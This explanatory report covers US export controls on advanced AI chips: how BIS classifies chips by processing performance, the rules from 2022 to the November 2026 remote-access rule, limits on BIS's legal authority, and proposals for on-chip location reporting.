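# US export controls on advanced AI chips and the feasibility of on-chip security mechanisms

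## AI chips, how they are sold, and the law that controls their export

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep China from getting them. The restrictions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. A company needs permission from BIS to send such a chip to a restricted country or customer. Once the chip has left the United States, BIS has few ways to find out where it went.

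One proposed way to improve enforcement is to equip chips with a mechanism that lets the seller or the government check where they are. In early December 2026, a requirement of this kind was pending in Congress, and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had begun asking some foreign customers to accept such checks. Whether the idea is good depends partly on engineering and partly on how the chip trade and export law already work.

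### What an AI chip does and where it sits

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and a computer must multiply and add those numbers trillions of times to train or run it. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Each unit repeats one operation, the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images. A typical AI chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so any ranking of chips by computing power has to account for the precision of the numbers used.

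Developers train large AI models on many chips at once. A typical server built around Nvidia's H100, the chip that set the standard for the field in 2023, holds eight of them joined by fast links, and some newer systems join 72 GPUs in one rack. A large data center holds tens of thousands of chips or more. Through remote access, a company in one country can rent the computing power of chips in another over a network, so checking where a chip is may not reveal anything about who is using it.

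### From designer to user

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to make them, above all the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways the chips are then sold. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and others buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to a great many resellers, most of them small and scattered around the world.

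A chip sold by Nvidia may therefore change hands four or five times before anyone uses it. Invoices and shipping papers record these transfers, but different firms in different jurisdictions hold them, and they can be forged. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing the full path of every chip is not feasible. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to an unauthorized place or user, and the large number of small resellers creates many opportunities for it.

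### The powers of the Commerce Department

BIS takes its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The act authorizes controls on exports, on re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and on transfers within a foreign country. It also allows BIS to list controlled goods and to demand licenses for them. And it exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments before making a rule. That is why chip controls can arrive so abruptly. The latest, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, the day of its publication, with the comment period still to come. (Readers who consult it will find "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they expect "AI"; an executive order requires the term.)

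The rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS defines a license as its authorization for an export, re-export or other regulated activity, and a license exception as a standing permission for shipments that meet stated conditions. Exporters that need a license may still get one, depending largely on how BIS reviews applications. BIS can change its review policy without changing the list of controlled goods. It did so in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

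Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups, three of which matter for AI chips. D:1 is for national security concerns and D:4 is for missile technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the third, D:5, as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count of 22 countries in D:5, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

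According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 an exporter of advanced AI chips needed a license to ship to about 40 countries. It also needed one to ship anywhere in the world if the customer, or the customer's ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. This second requirement stops a Chinese firm from buying the chips through a subsidiary in Europe. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations that require a license, because BIS judges the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the seller files reports.

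BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names specific foreign companies, institutions and people. A seller needs a license to send a listed party controlled goods, and often uncontrolled goods too, even if the destination country alone would not trigger that requirement. Listed parties can evade these controls by trading under new names. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the extension that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. The gap in coverage is smaller for AI chips than for other goods because the headquarters test covers many of the same affiliates.

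Export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because most AI chips are made in Taiwan and many never enter the country. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to these chips. Broadly, it makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it was made using specified US technology or software, or in a factory that depends on equipment derived from such technology, as practically every advanced chip factory does. A version written for AI chips, which BIS revised in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, applies whatever the destination. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept that worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster. A Taiwanese server builder selling to a Malaysian reseller is therefore bound by US law, even though no American is party to the sale.

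### Which chips the rules cover

Each entry on BIS's control list has a classification number. Number 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them; a "controlled AI chip" is one that falls under either. A separate paragraph of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Whether a chip is covered depends on two quantities, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines in full.

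Total processing performance, or TPP, measures raw power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The operations per second on a data sheet already include the doubling, so that figure only needs to be multiplied by the bit length. Multiplying by bit length removes the advantage a chip would gain from working on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

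Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors. The thresholds combine the two:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a, by power alone | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a, by power and density | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| .b, higher power | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
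| .b, higher density | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros, but the rule excludes that shortcut. TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, which also appears in The Vanguard USA, implies a similar 16,000 per chip. The H100 has a logic area of about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.

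Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the rules tightened. By its widely reported specifications, it performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip the same size as the H100, for a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. That puts it about 30 points of TPP below one threshold of paragraph .b and 0.3 of density below the other, so Nvidia evidently designed it to stay just under the limits. The formula does not count memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model, as opposed to training one, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The US government later restricted the H20 through a separate instruction to Nvidia.

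BIS added density to the test in October 2023, when its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave 3A090 its current paragraphs .a and .b. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the purpose was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but the density would still be 19 and paragraph .a would still apply. The designer would have to cut it into ten to get each piece under 1,600 and out of the rule, and the buyer would then have to wire ten chips together to do the work of one, losing time and power moving data between them.

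Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centers are exempt from both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. The exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, so makers may be tempted to label data center chips for other uses. BIS has tried to prevent one form of this by requiring companies that make or package advanced logic chips to presume that each chip falls under paragraph .a and is meant for data centers, unless they can show otherwise. They can do so, for instance, with a data sheet from a designer that BIS has approved or, in some cases, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions for designers in certain countries.

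### What a seller is supposed to know

A company that exports a controlled chip without the required license can face civil penalties regardless of what it knew. Cases where chips are diverted after a lawful sale are harder. Suppose a server builder sells to a reseller in a country to which such exports need no license, and the reseller then ships the servers to China. The reseller has broken US law even if it is a foreign company, because "the law follows the goods", as official guidance quoted by Avellar and Grunewald puts it. The server builder and Nvidia, which supplied the chips, are liable only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

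BIS defines "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, including "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. It infers such awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. Sellers must therefore inquire before going ahead when a transaction shows warning signs, known as "red flags", such as a customer with no business history or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule adds another red flag, which arises when a foreign data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its own customers, and that the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. Sellers also may not "self-blind" by arranging not to receive awkward information.

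For years the broader half of this definition had little practical effect. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) dates the change to July 2025, when an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution with BIS and the Justice Department over sales to China. BIS based its part of the settlement on what the company had reason to know, including circumstances it was aware were highly probable, as well as on actual knowledge.

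The standard is still fairly easy for a seller to meet, because the seller must not ignore what it sees but ordinarily sees very little after the sale. A chip that reported its own location would change that, since a seller who received a report placing a chip in the wrong country could hardly claim ignorance. It is unclear from the definition whether a seller who could collect such reports but chooses not to is willfully avoiding facts, which is one reason some people want Congress to require the reports.

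### Reporting on a chip and limiting its use

Proposals for on-chip security mechanisms differ most in what the mechanism can do to the chip. Some only report information. A chip might answer a timed signal from a server at a known place, which limits how far it can be from that server, or sign a message with a secret key to prove which chip it is. If the answer is wrong or never comes, the chip keeps computing, and people have to impose any consequence, such as a call to the customer, an inspection, or a refusal to sell more. Avellar and Grunewald put the checks they review in this class, since these are designed to detect violations and need investigators and penalties to back them up.

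Use-limiting mechanisms directly restrict what a chip can do. A chip might be designed not to run outside an approved country, to stop working unless its owner renews a digital license, or to slow its connections to other chips so that no one can assemble a large cluster. These limits could keep a smuggler from benefiting from the theft even if no official ever learned of it. Errors would also do much more harm than in a reporting mechanism, where a false alarm takes someone a few hours to explain. A false alarm in a use-limiting mechanism could shut down a customer's data center, and an attacker who gained control of the mechanism could do so deliberately.

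A mechanism that only reports and one that limits what a chip can do both need a chip that can prove its identity and firmware that its owner cannot secretly replace. A software update might later add a limit to a chip that could only report when it left the factory, so a buyer who accepts reporting has to trust whoever signs the updates not to add a limit.

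## What the Commerce Department restricts, from 2022 to the November 2026 rule

BIS has revised its AI chip controls roughly once a year since 2022. Most revisions targeted a legal way around the previous version: chips with slower links, clusters of smaller chips, memory bought separately and, most recently, chips rented abroad. But since mid-2025, the government has loosened its policy on sales to China itself, allowing some chips that it had previously blocked.

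### Chips, memory and factories, 2022 to January 2025

The first controls came on October 7, 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, BIS restricted certain advanced chips, transactions that supplied supercomputers, dealings with some firms on the Entity List, and some chipmaking equipment. It also warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments kept US officials from checking how their goods were used.

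The 2022 controls covered a chip only if it was powerful and could also exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links but about the same AI computing power as the A100 and H100 they replaced. Chinese developers trained large models on them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. A chip now needed a license if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

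The October 2023 rule also extended the license requirement for chips beyond China and Macau to about 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would presume approval for most of the added countries and denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5. BIS said it wanted to restrict China's access to "critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". The rule also introduced the headquarters test described earlier, which covers chips "for an entity" that meets the test. Three years later, BIS interpreted the word "for" broadly.

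An AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it, but until late 2024 the controls on AI hardware concentrated on the processor. That December, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes the new controls on this memory and on the tools that make advanced chips. BIS claimed authority over specified foreign-made tools if they contained even one US-origin chip, and told sellers to presume that every such tool did. It also added 140 names to the Entity List at the same time.

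In January 2025 BIS issued a rule aimed at chip factories, in response to press reports in late 2024 that chips TSMC made for another customer were found in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. The rule created the presumption, described earlier, that an advanced logic chip is controlled. A factory or packager can most easily overcome this presumption by working for a trusted designer. An "approved" designer has applied to BIS by name and passed review by a government committee, while an "authorized" designer qualifies by meeting set criteria, mainly about where it is headquartered. The rule contained a deadline of April 13, 2026, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a few days beforehand.

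### The AI Diffusion Rule

Each of these rules named countries, companies or products to restrict. On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It instead required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and listed who was exempt.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips under a license exception. Exports to Macau and the D:5 countries faced denial. Every other country, including India, Poland and Brazil, got a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

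Small orders did not need a license. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could obtain a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The rule also contained the first export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights gets the results of the training without owning the chips used for it.

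BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS cited the burden on companies, the harm to American innovation and the damage to relations with other countries. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. BIS did not confirm until May 31, 2026, in new guidance, that the 2023 headquarters test remained in force. In the same guidance, BIS said that legitimate data center operators could keep using the chips they had.

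### Selling to China: the H20 and the H200

The H20 fell just under the published thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license until the government began requiring one in April 2025. Nvidia reported selling about $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement, then taking a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licenses, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would hand over 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, by which time Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases.

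The H200 is a much larger concession than the H20. It matches the H100 in arithmetic performance, with a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20, and has more and faster memory than the H100. Under the policy BIS adopted on January 15, 2026, it reviews applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit covers memory speed, which TPP does not measure. AMD's MI325X meets both limits, though its TPP of 20,919 is only just low enough. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is far over the TPP limit.

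To get case-by-case review, an exporter must show or certify that:

- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the policy appeared, and exports will not delay any order from a US customer;
- production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for US users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to US customers for use at home;
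- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test each shipment there, using a sample that the laboratory picks;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list any remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

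The 50 percent cap still allows large exports to China. For every 100,000 H200s Nvidia ships to American customers, it may send 50,000 to China, about the entire basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given India.

The policy is otherwise narrow. It covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must go to America for testing before they can be sent to China. Shipments to China from anywhere else and sales to Chinese companies' operations in third countries still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company might therefore get approval for H200s in Shanghai but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Singapore. The laboratory confirms how powerful the chips are before they leave. After they arrive, the safeguards are mainly the buyer's screening and physical security, which BIS may check by any method it thinks appropriate.

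BIS expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of the H200 for Chinese customers. The company said it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

### The November 2026 rule and rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could still rent them. According to Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips from about 2023, as data centers there bought hardware and rented its computing power to customers in China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but Sheppard points out that there was little reason to smuggle chips when renting them appeared to be legal at the time.

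The rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* targets this business. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on November 15 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect four days later. The announcement says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual in an agency's press release about its own regulation. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

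The central provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. According to BIS, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer controlled AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there ("restricted companies" from here on). A large amount means more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. No license exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

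The new section covers data centers in any foreign country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes allied countries, and WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for facilities run by American companies. Sheppard observes that nothing in the section stops a Chinese company from renting chips in a data center inside the United States, because those chips have never left the country.

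### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Sheppard puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is 757.96. Access to 758 H100s therefore exceeds the limit, and since the chips usually come eight to a server, that means 95 servers. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
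| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a small installation by industry standards. An H100 server draws at most about 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them need roughly one megawatt, whereas BIS told exporters in May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule would have, because that rule let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a license.

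It is still enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The same training would take about five months on 758 of those chips. Leading developers now use far more computing than that, so the rule does more to keep restricted companies from matching those developers with rented chips than to keep them from training useful models.

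The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, regardless of the data center's size. A data center with 50,000 H100s stays under the limit if it rents 700 of them to one Chinese customer and the rest to unrestricted customers. It is uncertain whether it would also stay under the limit if it rented 300 each to three Chinese customers, who together would have access to 14.2 million TPP. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule is unclear on whether to add separate customers together.

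The rule adds up a customer's capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the customer's chips between them. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one. A customer with 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 more in Thailand has access to about 6.3 million TPP in each country and 12.7 million in total, which is over the limit if the two sites are linked. The link can be purely digital. Most cloud companies already link their data centers this way, so they may find it hard to say where one pool of capacity ends and another begins.

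### What the seller now has to find out

The November 2026 rule requires sellers to look for warning signs, not just heed the ones they see, as before. A company that sells chips or servers to a foreign data center must obtain information about how the data center screens its own customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The screening must establish whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers.

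A data center that cannot or will not answer raises the red flag mentioned earlier. If the seller ships without resolving it, BIS will presume the seller knew of a prohibited use. Suppose a server builder asks a data center in Malaysia who its customers are, and the operator declines, citing confidentiality. If the builder ships anyway, it is in the same legal position as if the operator had said the chips were for a large Chinese tenant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that suppliers can no longer treat a lack of information as a sign that they need no license.

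BIS also counts computing that goes to an unrestricted customer if that customer trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or merely provides models to one. A startup in Singapore that rents 1,000 H100s and sells a finished model to a firm in Beijing could put the data center it rents from over the limit, even though neither the data center nor the chip seller has a contract with the Beijing firm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to have to renegotiate existing contracts to get information about the companies their customers serve.

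Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product can ordinarily be exempt from the EAR if US components make up only a small share of its value. The exemption does not apply when someone re-exports a foreign-built server containing controlled US chips and knows that it is going to a prohibited use.

### Chips that are already abroad

The rule also applies to chips that a data center bought lawfully before the rule existed. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer", even if the chips stay in the same rack and the same company runs them. An operator that starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies therefore needs a license for hardware it already owns, whether or not it took part in the original export. Sellers must now warn their customers of this.

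Data centers already serving such customers before publication have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and stresses that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied. The provision does not define a "significant volume" of computing power, though 12 million TPP is the natural reading. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions", which is vaguer than a penalty but serious for a business that needs new chips every year or two.

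Some operators may already have needed a license under the 2023 rule. In the preamble, BIS reads that rule's phrase "for an entity" to cover any data center where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as insisting that the control was never limited to buyers and recipients, and as advising companies in violation to report themselves. The 50 percent test has no minimum size, so under this reading a data center with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to one Chinese company has needed a license since 2023, even though it is far below 12 million TPP. Lawyers dispute this reading, and whether the law covers remote access at all.

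### The exemption for recommender systems

The new section does not apply to computing power that a data center provides only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The definition covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content based on factors such as a user's past behavior. It excludes anything that generates new content. To use the exemption, a company must report the arrangement to BIS.

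A Chinese video app could thus rent thousands of H100s abroad to choose each viewer's next clip, but would lose the exemption if it also used them to write captions. The same chips can do both jobs, and the tenant can switch between them by loading different software. Because the switch wouldn't change the hardware or its location, BIS would have to learn of it from the operator or the tenant.

### Six countries that need a license for the chips themselves

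The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to the chips and servers themselves, regardless of who will use the computing power or how much of it they will use. When reviewing each application, BIS will consider US security interests, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent do not need a license, but the seller must file a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity.

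From these reports, BIS will regularly learn where a large class of chips is supposed to be, but the information comes from the seller and covers only the transaction, not what happens to the chips later. BIS can add countries to the list. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a worse standing in the export control system.

Holland & Knight lists a sixth destination, the United Arab Emirates, where a license is required unless only approved entities take part. BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the UAE, and the requirement is probably not new. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) reports that BIS moved the country to a more favorable group in July 2026 but kept a license requirement for AI chips, with exemptions for an approved list. The list included Emirati government agencies and eight American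 companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. It also included the Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42, but only for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. The November rule seems to carry this arrangement into the new system.

### Designers and factories

A company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The January 2025 rule had left some room for this, because a factory or packager could vouch for the finished chip, for instance by its transistor count, even if the designer was neither approved nor authorized.

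The November rule closes that route for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, a country in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five newly restricted countries. National Law Review explains that these designers must now generally be approved or authorized themselves. It advises factories to check both the location and the ultimate parent of each design customer, because either alone triggers the restriction. A second provision requires a license to ship certain advanced chips to any destination if they were made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

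This may hurt companies with no ties to China. Holland & Knight points out that a designer can count as authorized only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, and that Israel, which has a substantial chip design industry, is in neither group. An Israeli designer not approved by name therefore faced disruption from the day the rule took effect.

### What remains of the Diffusion Rule

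The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, its tiers and quotas, its control on model weights and its special authorizations for data centers. It restores the older list of about 40 countries, with the five additions. BIS kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips described earlier. It also kept an exception that lets private companies outside the D:5 countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such items, if they have no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this exception, a Taiwanese company assembling servers in Malaysia would need a license for the chips it puts into them.

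## Where the Commerce Department's authority and capacity run out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now claims authority over who rents AI chips in Malaysia, as well as who buys them. Part of that claim may exceed what the statute allows. Where the law is clear, BIS either does not know where the chips are or has too few people to check. Chips that report their location would give BIS information, but they would not expand its legal authority, and staff would still have to act on the reports.

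### Why renting a chip may not count as an export

A company exports a chip by shipping it out of the United States, and exports software or technical data by transmitting them. A customer who rents computing power sends data to someone else's machine and gets results back without possessing the chip. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) concluded that the EAR do not cover this service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

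BIS (2014) kept to its earlier position when it considered software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out that cloud companies have built their compliance systems on that position for nearly twenty years.

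The 2009 opinion left two openings, the first of which concerns what Americans may do. US persons need a license to provide any service, including computing, that they know will directly assist certain missile or chemical and biological weapons work. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has since warned that Americans who help train AI models for companies based in D:5 countries may need a license if they know the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These limits do not cover an ordinary commercial chatbot, regardless of who trains it.

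BIS can also restrict cloud use through its controls on hardware. If it allowed a computer to be exported on the condition that certain people not use it, even over a network, that condition still applied after a cloud company installed the machine. But BIS made an exception for services that pool many machines, where nobody can tell which one a given customer is using, and that exception covered much of the cloud business. The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by adding up the capacity available to restricted companies across linked data centers, so it does not matter which machine does the work.

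The rule covers remote rentals of chips only indirectly, through licenses for the hardware. WilmerHale doubts that the statute authorizes the whole rule. In its reading, BIS appears to be regulating a service that foreign companies provide, which the agency had long treated as outside its rules. BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

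When the House debated that bill in January 2026, members described existing law in two different ways (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who managed the time for the Democrats, said only that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it. Lawler's reading would leave much of the November rule without a legal basis, while Amo's leaves BIS room to argue that its existing powers cover remote access.

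BIS can reasonably argue that it has authority over changes in who uses an exported chip and for what. The Export Control Reform Act covers transfers within a foreign country, and the EAR define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. The argument is strongest for a new sale, because BIS could refuse the license. It is weaker for a chip sold years ago without conditions, when the only change is that a different customer logs in. Companies would find it hard to challenge BIS on this point in court, because the act exempts it from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency decisions. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had exceeded the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. The gap in BIS's legal authority may remain until Congress acts.

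### A lawful chip with a Chinese customer

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data center in Malaysia with 250 servers, each holding eight H100s. The seller needed no license to ship them because the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The cloud company also needs no license to rent 94 of the servers to an AI developer in Shanghai that is on no US blacklist and does no military work. Those 752 chips add up to 11.9 million TPP, just under the limit of 12 million, and make up well under half of the data center's chips.

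If the developer then rents one more server, the total rises to 760 chips and 12.03 million TPP, and the operator needs a license that it did not need the day before. The chips have not moved, so a location check would correctly place all of them in Malaysia on both days.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, makes the same objection with a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. To tell these customers apart, BIS needs contracts, billing records or the logs that show which customer had which machines. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of such records, in which a cloud provider would calculate each customer's computing as

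operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Total chip-hours measure the work a customer has done, whereas the 12 million limit applies to the capacity it can use at one time. Ten thousand chips for an hour and ten chips for a thousand hours come to the same total, but only the first would exceed the limit. An auditor checking compliance with the November rule would therefore need the allocation logs as well as the total. A customer can also split its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would need a system for providers to share information, like the one banks use against fraud.

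### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill adds "remote access" alongside exports, re-exports and transfers in the Export Control Reform Act's provisions on licensing, enforcement and penalties. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a location other than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

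With that power, BIS could require a license for the rental itself, without having to treat a new customer as a transfer of hardware. It could also penalize both the customer and the provider. The definition sets no minimum amount of computing power and does not require the chip to be abroad. On its face, it would let BIS regulate a Chinese company's use of a data center in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover.

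The bill also refers broadly to "a foreign person" without listing countries, although one supporter told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. It covers negligent access, but criminal cases would still require the higher standard of intent in current law. The Commerce Department would have to inform one committee in each chamber of planned rules but would not need their approval.

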